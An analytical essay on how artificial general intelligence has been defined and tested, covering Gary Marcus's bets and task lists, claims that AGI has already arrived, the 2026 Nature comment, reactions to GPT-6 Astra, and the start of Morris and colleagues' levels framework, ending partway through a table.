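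Marcus stressed reliability because AI systems learn from a great deal of data about common situations and very little about rare ones, so they can look excellent until something unusual happens. A few weeks before his letter, a Tesla that its owner had summoned by remote control drove into a parked jet. Marcus thought people had better ways of reasoning about situations they had never seen. He and Ernest Davis later cited unreliability in their reply to the claim that LLMs were already AGI.

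The length of task a model can complete can depend heavily on how reliably it must succeed. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can work by itself on tasks of about 12 hours if it only has to succeed half the time, but on tasks of only about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. If the model were equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, the second figure would be nearly four hours. Length alone therefore doesn't explain its failures, and it also fails at some fairly short tasks.

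Marcus asked only for reliability comparable to a person's, though, and people also fail at 12-hour tasks. Anyone applying his definition needs to know the human failure rate as well as the machine's. Morris and colleagues treat reliability as part of performance, which seems right and means that a tester can measure it.

### The five challenges and the bet

To make the bet workable, Marcus adapted five tasks that he and Davis had written. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

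1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from talking to a non-expert, without just gluing together existing libraries;
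5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five tasks, since Marcus reasoned that one or two successes wouldn't establish the "general" in AGI. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, report that other people raised the stake to $500,000 within days, and that Goertzel thought completing the tasks would mark real progress. Musk had not replied when they wrote the article.

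Under the bet's three-of-five rule, an adult who can follow films and novels but can't cook, program or formalise a proof would score two and fall short of general intelligence. A machine could win with the film, the novel and the proofs, without doing any practical job.

The original wording also allowed three separate programs to win. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, a requirement he thought was obvious. Adams and colleagues had worried about the same loophole. They called it the "big switch statement", a simple program that identifies each task and passes it to the right specialized program.

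It can be hard to say what counts as a single system. A chatbot may pass a request to one of several models, and to a calculator or a search engine, while the user sees one product. The systems are easier to separate in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AGI Society notes that an unreleased model found the proof and GPT-6 Astra then put it into checkable form, so Astra gets credit only for that second step.

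### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus eventually found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, and the two agreed on a new list in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes ten tasks, four of them from the 2022 letter.

| Who could be expected to do it | Task | In the 2022 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers | Yes, in simpler form |
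| Ordinary adults | Answer questions about a new novel | Yes |
| Ordinary adults | Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | No |
| Ordinary adults | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | No |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No |
| Experts | Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Yes |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No |
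| The most proficient people | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No |
| The most proficient people | Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | No |
| The most proficient people | Convert arbitrary proofs into checkable form | Yes |

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity. Developers can't use ten completely separate systems, but they may adapt a system to each task if this takes modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges decides who wins.

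Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But ordinary adults and experts can do only six of the tasks, so the machine also needs to do two from the last group. Even if one of those is converting proofs, the other requires producing a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, which hardly anyone could do. No person could complete eight of the tasks.

Forecasters on the site Metaculus thought the tasks in the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage were much harder for AI than Marcus's original five. In early 2025, they gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning the bet. They also gave AI a 96 per cent chance of managing at least three of the original five tasks before 2030.

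### Where the five stand in late 2026

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He has a stake in the answer and the judges haven't ruled, but the evidence of success mostly falls short of the tasks as he worded them.

In February 2024 Google showed its Gemini 1.5 Pro model answering questions about a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton. People have been writing about that film for a century, so the model may have already known the plot. Models have since scored well on multiple-choice questions about videos up to an hour long. A lenient judge might accept what models can do now under the 2022 wording of the film challenge, which doesn't require a new film. The 2024 version requires one, and a fair test would use a two-hour film on the day of its release,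 with questions that aren't multiple choice.

**The novel.** *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), by Marzena Karpinska and colleagues, came close to testing this task. Readers of recently published novels wrote pairs of nearly identical statements about them, one true and one false, and a model got credit only if it judged both correctly. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 56 per cent, against about 97 per cent for human readers. Models have improved so much since then that the 2024 score is a poor guide to today's performance. This is probably one of the two tasks that models are closest to achieving, but doing it "reliably" still requires a score near that of human readers.

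AI agents now write programs far longer than the 10,000 lines in Marcus's coding challenge. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude had ported about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. But the old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and Sumner is an expert. Earlier that year Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of Claude agents write a new 100,000-line compiler. He too was an expert and supervised the work with extensive tests, and the compiler had known faults.

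A non-expert can't be expected to supply all the details an AI would need to write the code. A florist might ask for a program to plan deliveries and forget to mention that lilies can't share a van with a customer's cat, so the AI would have to ask. The requirement that the code be bug-free is even harder to meet, and arguably a mistake, because it goes far beyond the human reliability required by Marcus's own definition. Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* estimates that finished commercial software has between 1 and 25 errors per thousand lines, so 10,000 lines from a professional would contain between 10 and 250 errors.

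The other task close to success is putting mathematical proofs into a form that can be verified by a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. OpenAI used Astra to put its Navier–Stokes proof into that form and check it. In September 2025 Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., formalised a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks, building on work begun by human volunteers.

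The word "arbitrary" remains a difficulty, because many published proofs rely on results in other papers that nobody has formalised, and converting one proof may mean converting those papers too. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task, the bettors limited it to proofs that rest, more or less, on material already in the proof checkers' libraries. The AI must convert 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. A system that could convert 90 per cent of such papers would have a 12 per cent chance of converting all 20.

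**The kitchen** challenge is the furthest from being met. Wikipedia's article on AGI describes the coffee test as "substantially approached", citing a humanoid robot, Figure 01, that learned in 2024 to work a pod coffee machine from video demonstrations. This is generous, because the robot didn't have to find the kitchen, the machine or the coffee. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had one robot make espresso for a whole day at a machine it had trained on, and others tidy kitchens they had never seen. The coffee test combines these two abilities, which the company showed in separate demonstrations. In a blog post, *The robot coffee test*, the investor Gunz (2026) gives 2034 as experts' median forecast for a robot that makes coffee in three unfamiliar homes without a mistake, which is much less than a competent cook has to do.

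Marcus arranged the tasks from the easiest for most people to those that need the most expertise. He put the kitchen task third and the proofs last, so the order is a poor predictor of which tasks AI would manage first.

### Does AGI need a body?

The kitchen task is the only one of the five that needs a robot. People disagree about whether it belongs on the list, partly because they disagree about how a machine could become intelligent. Morris and colleagues, citing Shanahan, allow that some knowledge may require experience of the physical world. If so, developers would need robots to build an AGI, even one that only did office work.

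Morris and colleagues think the ability to do physical work makes a system more general but shouldn't be a requirement for AGI. The usual example in their favour is Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence nobody doubted, although for most of his adult life he couldn't use his hands to make a cup of coffee. But Hawking did have the understanding that the coffee test is supposed to measure, since he could have told an assistant how to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and would have noticed if the assistant picked up the wrong ingredient.

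One way to tell whether a robot is limited by its hardware or its intelligence is to let a person operate it by remote control. In 2024 researchers at Stanford did this with Mobile ALOHA, a pair of arms on wheels that cost about $32,000, and cooked a three-course meal, so the hardware was evidently good enough. The Queensland Brain Institute draws the same conclusion from agile robots such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas, and attributes robots' limitations to their difficulty in making sense of the world.

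If that is right, leaving out physical tasks excuses a weakness in the AI itself, not only in its motors. It seems unreasonable to require an AGI to have a body, but more reasonable to require that it could learn to control one, at least for those who want the term to cover everything people do. Some of the skill involved, such as knowing how hard to grip an egg, isn't what most people mean by thinking, so there will still be no clear boundary between physical skill and intelligence.

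Convenience, rather than a view of what intelligence is, has often decided whether lists include physical tasks. Adams and colleagues, who had adopted the coffee test, also proposed a virtual pupil that attends a real high school on a screen, so that researchers needn't wait for better robots. Hidden staff would describe the classroom to it if necessary. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because progress in hardware is hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

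### Failing a list and passing it

Morris and colleagues write that failing some of Marcus's tasks may show that a system isn't an AGI, but that passing them may not show that it is. How much a failure shows depends on whether people would fail too. Most ten-year-olds could pass the coffee test, so a robot that can't lacks an ordinary human ability. Failing the Marcus–Brundage list is almost no evidence against a machine, because ordinary people would also fail it.

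Passing is weak evidence of general intelligence because, as with the driving test, skills that go together in people may not go together in a machine, especially if its developers had years to prepare for a published list. MIRI gives the example of driverless cars. An AI researcher in the 1960s might well have taken one as a sign of AGI, since it has to act by itself at speed in an unpredictable world. Google got its cars to drive partly by mapping almost every road in great detail beforehand, which did not help them with other tasks.

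Marcus is cautious about passed tests for much the same reason. He was impressed by Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and felt vindicated because it had kept symbolic notes on how each game worked, as he had long argued AI should. But he wrote that the important question was how robust the ability would be, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

Adding more tasks has limited value, because developers can prepare for fifty as well as five. Adams and colleagues suggested choosing the setting at random, for example by using a preschool or textbook that the developers don't know in advance. Judges could also keep the tasks themselves secret until the day of the test. That would make a pass much more convincing, but it would be harder to find anyone willing to bet $100,000 on tasks they hadn't seen.

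## The claim that AGI is already here

Since 2023 some people have argued that AI is already general. In March of that year Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They wrote that people could reasonably view the model as an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI.

### Sparks in GPT-4

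Bubeck and colleagues borrowed their definition from a statement that 52 researchers signed in 1994. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The signatories were writing about people, so they didn't need to set a minimum level of planning or learning for intelligence. Applying the definition to a machine requires one, but the Microsoft team mostly relied on loose comparisons with people and earlier models.

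The team chose tasks that roughly covered the list. GPT-4 proved in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It wrote programs, answered questions about what people in a story were thinking, and drew a map of the rooms it had visited in a text adventure. Bubeck says in Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast that he was persuaded by a unicorn GPT-4 drew by writing code for shapes and lines. Earlier neural networks could label pictures of cats and dogs, but he thought they never really grasped what a cat was, while GPT-4 seemed to him to understand what a unicorn is.

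The paper also reports that GPT-4 often got sums like 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 wrong when it had to answer at once. When told to write out the steps first, it got all of them right with numbers up to 40, and 90 per cent with numbers up to 200. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't plan ahead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the paper in *Microsoft Research Paper Claims Sparks of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested more narrowly that it couldn't do any step it hadn't written down. His explanation has held up better, since developers later got much better results by training models to write out long chains of reasoning.

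Mowshowitz described the paper's method as mostly "look at all these tasks GPT-4 did well on". The proof about primes, for example, appears in many textbooks, so GPT-4 may only have had to make it rhyme. In *The Sparks of AGI?*, Marcus raised a more basic problem. Neither company had disclosed what was in the training data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a task was new to the model, and a claim that a machine can solve new problems depends on that. He also jokingly asked whether a calculator could count as an early yet incomplete AGI, and the word "incomplete" does make the paper's claim very hard to refute.

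Other researchers objected to the paper's tone. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), thought it showed interesting phenomena and then made "over-the-top claims". According to OnMSFT's *Microsoft says new AI exhibits signs of human-like reasoning abilities*, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University saw it as an example of companies using the research-paper format for publicity.

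These criticisms weaken the paper as evidence, but they don't show that its conclusion was wrong. Within weeks, millions of people were giving GPT-4 tasks that Microsoft hadn't chosen, and it could evidently do a great many of them, though not reliably.

### From "incomplete" to "already here"

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, went further than Microsoft had. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig is Russell's co-author on the AI textbook. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

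1. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers had in mind.
2. LLMs perform competently at tasks that nobody trained them for, and often at tasks nobody had thought of.
3. LLMs have therefore crossed the line between narrow and general intelligence.
4. Their many flaws show that they do some things badly, not that they are narrow.
5. So they are AGI, though an early and poor version of it.

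They support step 2 with five kinds of generality. LLMs can discuss any topic that people have written about online. They do many kinds of task, from summarising to customer support. They can work in several modalities, such as text, images and sound. They use dozens of languages, and can translate between pairs of languages even if they have seen no translations between them. Finally, they are instructable, meaning they can learn in context.

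Of the five kinds of generality, instructability matters most here, because MIRI's bundle of narrow programs could have the other four but not this one. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of "equiantonyms", which are opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". Both a person and an LLM can start looking for more as soon as they are given the definition.

They also write that people should judge general intelligence with a scorecard that has many dimensions, rather than a yes or no. Their title amounts to a yes, which fits poorly with this view and with part of their own evidence. They argue that abilities which seem to appear suddenly in larger models have usually grown gradually. A test can make steady improvement look sudden if it gives no credit for partly correct answers. For example, if a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right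 60 per cent of the time, it will get the whole answer right less than 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

The two claims are compatible if the line they have in mind depends on what kinds of requests a system can accept, while the scorecard measures how well it carries them out. On that reading, a model that attempts any written task but does most of them badly would already be general, though many people would not call it intelligent.

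### The ENIAC comparison

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people decades from now to recognise the LLMs of 2023 as the first AGIs. They compare these models with ENIAC, completed in 1945, which people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though modern computers are vastly faster and more dependable. ENIAC could repeat instructions and choose between them, so people could program it for almost any calculation, unlike the earlier Differential Analyzer.

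The comparison with ENIAC shows that a machine can be general and unreliable, since ENIAC's vacuum tubes kept burning out and it is still considered a computer. But a general-purpose computer has an exact definition. It can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and engineers can show that a machine meets this definition. Intelligence has no such definition, so supporters can't show in the same way that an LLM qualifies.

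The comparison with ENIAC may also be misleading because LLMs may have a different kind of shortcoming. ENIAC needed more speed, more memory and better parts, which engineers could supply without changing the basic idea. LLMs may need an ability they lack entirely, such as retaining what they learn from one week to the next.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply to complaints about flaws by saying that fixing all of them, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence, "which is a whole other project". They are right about fixing every flaw, but they leave out the intermediate goal of fixing only the flaws that competent people don't have, which is what most of the critics were asking for.

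### Prescriptive and empirical criticism

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why people were reluctant to call LLMs AGI: healthy scepticism about the tests, commitment to a rival theory of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic effects. They share some of the scepticism about the tests, noting that LLMs that pass law and medical exams aren't qualified to be lawyers or doctors, because developers may have tuned them to exactly that type of question.

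Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish two kinds of criticism from supporters of rival AI theories. A prescriptive critic says that an AGI must not only pass the test but also work in a certain way, for instance by manipulating symbols. They answer that passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should improve the test. An empirical critic says that a system that doesn't work that way will never pass. They consider this criticism useful for deciding what to research, but say that a system that passes a well-made test refutes it.

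This approach is a good way to sort out arguments about symbols, and it amounts to judging a system by what it can do rather than how it does it. It is less useful against critics who think the system doesn't perform well enough yet, because they make no claims about how a machine must work or what it could never do. The approach also depends heavily on what counts as a well-made test. Once supporters accept that people may amend a test that proves too easy, they can't fairly complain about moving goalposts each time someone does.

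### A lowered bar

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), accusing the Google pair of "epic" goalpost-shifting. After consulting Goertzel and Legg, Marcus had already defined AGI as needing resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. The LLMs of 2023 were nowhere near reliable enough. Marcus and Davis reported that when they asked Legg on X whether he accepted his Google colleagues' argument, he was diplomatic and optimistic but agreed that it had lowered the standard for AGI.

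Legg's answer fits his informal definition, which requires a machine to succeed at the tasks people can typically do, not just attempt them.

Marcus and Davis also disputed the essay's claim that LLMs perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that humans can do, that people can pose and answer in ordinary language, and on which performance can be measured. They listed tasks that LLMs did badly, including summarising, writing factual prose, reading a full-length book and cross-examining a hostile witness. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could exclude cross-examination because nobody has a good measure of it, but their claim does cover five-digit multiplication, which Marcus and Davis said a nine-year-old could do better than an LLM.

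Engineers developed graphics processors (GPUs) for video games, and people later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. Physicists wanted the World Wide Web for sharing papers, and people later used it for shopping. Neither is an AGI, so having many unintended uses doesn't make something intelligent.

The conclusion is right, but the analogies don't quite answer the essay's argument. A GPU does nothing new until a programmer writes a program for it, so the programmer's intelligence explains the result. An LLM user can describe a new task in a sentence, and the model works out the rest. The GPU analogy therefore works well against an argument based on a long list of uses, but poorly against one based on the ability to follow new instructions.

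Marcus and Davis were more convincing when they said that nobody can know which parts of AGI are most important before somebody has built one. They suspected that it needed detailed models of the world and better planning, and that researchers hadn't yet invented some of the necessary parts. Their argument that everyone would use LLMs for everything if LLMs were AGI is weaker, because people have general intelligence and companies still use calculators to add up invoices.

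### The 2023 counterexamples in 2026

| What LLMs couldn't do, according to Marcus and Davis | Does it still hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Multiply five-digit numbers | No, if the model can write out its working or run a program |
| Count | Mostly not, for the same reason |
| Reliably follow the rules of chess | Not for the best models, though some others were still failing in 2025 |
| Reliably generalise family relationships | Unclear |
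| Avoid making things up | Yes |
| Drive as well as an average adult | Yes for LLMs, although specialised systems can drive |

Models improved at multiplication first. In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng found that OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning, could multiply numbers of up to about nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. Requiring the model to multiply without written steps would set a test that hardly any adults could pass.

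Chess took LLMs longer. When the website Kaggle held a tournament for them in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won, while the Chinese model Kimi K2 forfeited games because it couldn't find a legal move in four attempts.

The family example resembles a September 2023 experiment by Lukas Berglund and colleagues. GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed to name him when asked who her son was. Thousands of people have since repeated this example online, so a model could now get it right without being any better at generalising. Any published counterexample is most informative when it first appears, because developers may later fix the example without fixing the underlying weakness.

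Invented facts have been the most persistent problem. OpenAI's researchers argued in 2025 that models guess because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". On one test of obscure facts, the company's o4-mini answered 75 per cent of questions wrongly and declined to answer 1 per cent. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 26 per cent wrongly and declined 52 per cent, although it got slightly fewer answers right. So developers can reduce the problem a good deal, but people still have to check what models write. Models' judgment over longer periods is also unreliable. Huxiu reports that an AI running a small shop in San Francisco by itself fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

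Marcus and Davis's argument doesn't depend on multiplication, because they objected to a definition that lowered the bar for AGI, and no arithmetic score could settle that. The objection is weaker now, because the best models of 2026 would meet many standards that those of 2023 couldn't. But their lack of reliability and lasting learning is still a good reason for someone with Marcus's definition not to call them AGI.

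Some critics have gone much further than Marcus and Davis. Mind Matters' *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent* (2025) tested o1 with puzzles and argued that LLMs still did badly on prompts that differed even slightly from their training text. This generalisation was more reasonable in January 2025 than it is now, because Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do.

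### The argument moves to *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment that made the case again with better models to point to. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science, concluded that "by reasonable standards" AI systems are generally intelligent. They started from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests at the same university.)

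Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains their standard. General intelligence requires breadth (abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). It doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike way of working or superhuman abilities. No person meets the stricter requirements, so it would be unfair to impose them on a machine. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen says.

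They sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that LLMs had reached the expert tier, and they don't think general intelligence should require the superhuman tier, since few people would qualify.

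The tiers make sense for people, because somebody who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly remember a conversation from last week. An LLM may not remember one unless other software saves it. Reaching a harder tier implies reaching the easier ones only if abilities come in the same order in machines as in people, and they often don't. To show that a system can do "almost all" human cognitive tasks, testing many ordinary tasks would be more useful than testing a few difficult ones.

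The comment also answers objections. It argues that agents that act only when asked can still be intelligent, like the Oracle of Delphi, and that people make confident mistakes too. It also argues that slow learning doesn't show low intelligence, since a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year. Chollet's definition implies nearly the opposite about slow learning, because it gives the word "intelligence" a different meaning.

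### Objections to the *Nature* comment

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it anthropocentric bias to require a body. If controlling one's movements is partly a cognitive task, the lack of motor control counts against LLMs under that definition. Chen and colleagues could avoid this objection by explicitly excluding motor control from their definition, as Morris and colleagues do with physical tasks.

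Tim Maudlin objected to their argument that we judge other people's intelligence by behaviour and should do the same for machines. He said we also know that other people are human, which is itself evidence that they are intelligent. In his analogy, a shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* similarly says that the industry uses language to "forge the evidence" of thought.

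This is a sound reason to examine a machine more carefully than a person, but not to ignore the result. Somebody who bites into the apple, plants the seeds and gets a tree is no longer relying on appearances. A working 10,000-line program is closer to that kind of evidence than to a glance at the apple. Maudlin would still not be satisfied, since he thinks intelligence means producing the right behaviour in a way suitably similar to ours. His criterion concerns the process, so he and Chen are answering different questions.

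In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism of LLMs already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. To establish AGI, someone would have to find behaviour that the mechanism couldn't fully explain. But this standard would disqualify any machine that people understood completely, however capable it was, and it might also disqualify people if neuroscientists ever fully explained human behaviour.

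Marcus returned to the argument with two colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026). They say that Chen and colleagues confuse good benchmark results with flexibility in the real world. They describe an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings. A test that recorded only the final ratings would have missed this. It's a good example because the difference is partly one of performance, as an editor who never knows when to be unsure is worse at the job, whatever is going on inside.

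Their history is less convincing. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years until people recently reframed it in terms of economic work. But economic definitions are as old as the term. Gubrud defined AGI in 1997 largely by the jobs it could take over, and Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005. A later result also weakens their claim that AI's successes in mathematics mostly recombine existing techniques on fairly obscure problems. Later that year, an OpenAI model produced a computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

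A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), points out that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they obviously meant the same thing. The distinction matters because "AGI" is now associated with OpenAI's charter, Microsoft's contract and forecasts about jobs, and a reader can accept that an LLM has some general intelligence without agreeing to any of that.

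### Brockman and Huang

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He said people will look back and ask when somebody created AGI, and added, "I think it might be about this model" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He was particularly impressed that Astra could operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than a person.

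When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept, according to Huxiu. Saying this was much safer than it would have been a year earlier, when declaring AGI would have sent the question to an expert panel. The Next Web (2026) notes that OpenAI's official account didn't use the term. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age also reports.

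Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived, without Brockman's hedging. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang mentioned the 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips used to train Astra. Nvidia makes those chips, so he stood to benefit from the news.

Huang had also said earlier in the year, before Astra existed, that AGI had arrived. According to R&D World, he was then thinking of an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents would build a company like Nvidia. A system could meet the billion-dollar standard with one lucky product, much as it could pass Suleyman's test, and still fail at most of an office manager's job.

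The consultancy Forrester also accepted that AGI had arrived, but its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes the first of four stages of AGI as acting effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". OpenAI's charter, by contrast, calls for highly autonomous systems, and working "within a specific domain" is close to how most people would define narrow AI. Almost anyone can agree that AGI is here by Forrester's definition, which is a good reason not to count Forrester as agreeing with Brockman.

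Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher, thought nobody could support the claim because no definition was stable enough to measure Astra against. Walsh's objection is more useful because people can test it by looking for those trivial things.

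Huxiu goes further and argues that the disagreement itself proves Astra hasn't crossed the threshold, because the argument would have stopped if it had. This doesn't follow, because people who agree on all of Astra's scores can still disagree about whether it is AGI if they define the term differently. Better scores won't resolve that disagreement.

### Astra against the older tests

AGI Society pointed out on 10 September that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test. It therefore compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed since 1950, including Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, the robot student, Nilsson's employment test and the ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage chose.

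There is direct evidence for some of these. ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored close to the maximum with its reasoning preserved. OpenAI also reported results on newer benchmarks, which AGI Society collected.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work by typed commands | 57.9% |
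| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions | 57.2% |

It is hard to judge from these percentages whether AGI is already here, because they show the share of tasks completed without comparing it with human performance. Hardly anyone could score 57 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, while an experienced office worker might do very well on a test of computer use.

AGI Society could cite imitation game results only from earlier GPT models. A newer model would probably pass too with the right prompt, but an earlier model's pass doesn't strictly establish this. Companies change how a model talks from one version to the next, and GPT-4.5's results depended heavily on the persona it was given.

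The comparison has the same result for the Lovelace Test, which Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed in 2001. A machine passes if it creates something, such as a story, and its designers can't explain how it did so from what they know of its design. The test was meant to be hard to pass, since the designers of earlier programs could usually trace how a program produced its output. LLM developers are routinely unable to explain how a model wrote a particular story or poem, even when the work is unoriginal. The test therefore partly measures how little the designers understand, and a model could stop passing if interpretability research improved, even if the model were just as creative as before.

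The Piaget-MacGyver Room, a less familiar test on the AGI Society's list, suits Astra's situation better. Bringsjord and John Licato proposed it in 2012. The developers know in advance what objects will be in a room, but not what problem the machine will have to solve with them. This guards against preparation for a published list of tasks, and it tests resourcefulness, as Marcus wanted.

AGI Society's caution about the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a different model, also applies to the older tests. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, but Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra. To support their claim with these tests, someone would have to run as many of them as possible on the same version of Astra, and connect it to a robot for the coffee test.

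## Levels and scores in place of a finish line

In November 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed grading systems on a scale rather than asking whether they had crossed a line, as Brockman, Huang and their critics later did. They began with nine earlier definitions: Turing's test, Searle's strong AI, Gubrud's analogy with the brain, Legg and Goertzel's cognitive tasks, Shanahan's ability to learn, OpenAI's charter, Marcus's flexible and general intelligence, Suleyman's artificial capable intelligence, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim about LLMs. They drew on the strengths and weaknesses of these definitions to write six principles that they thought any definition of AGI should follow.

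### Six principles

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. Most of the nine definitions already did this, and it avoids requirements such as consciousness that nobody knows how to test.
2. Require both generality and performance. An LLM that can write code and do mathematics, but often gets them wrong, has breadth without enough depth. This was the paper's answer to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig.
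3. Count cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but don't require physical ones. Metacognitive tasks concern a system's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use, so it can't be general without them. Most definitions leave physical skills out, and robots lag behind other AI.
4. Judge potential, not deployment. Laws, customs and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use.
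5. Test realistic tasks that people value, a quality that researchers call ecological validity. Tests that a computer can mark are convenient, but they may miss the skills people want.
6. Describe the path to AGI, not just the end of it. Each level can then have its own tests, and governments can prepare for its particular risks.

The fourth and fifth principles can conflict. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL·E 2 as "Expert", the third of their five levels of AI performance. But they added that in practice it might be only "Competent", one level lower, because most users couldn't write prompts that produced its best results. They concluded that tests should approximate how a system performs in use. That is sensible advice, but a rating based on a system's potential shouldn't drop because its users write poor prompts.

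### Six levels and two columns

The framework is a table with performance down the side and generality across the top. Only two kinds of generality appear, "narrow" and "general".

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
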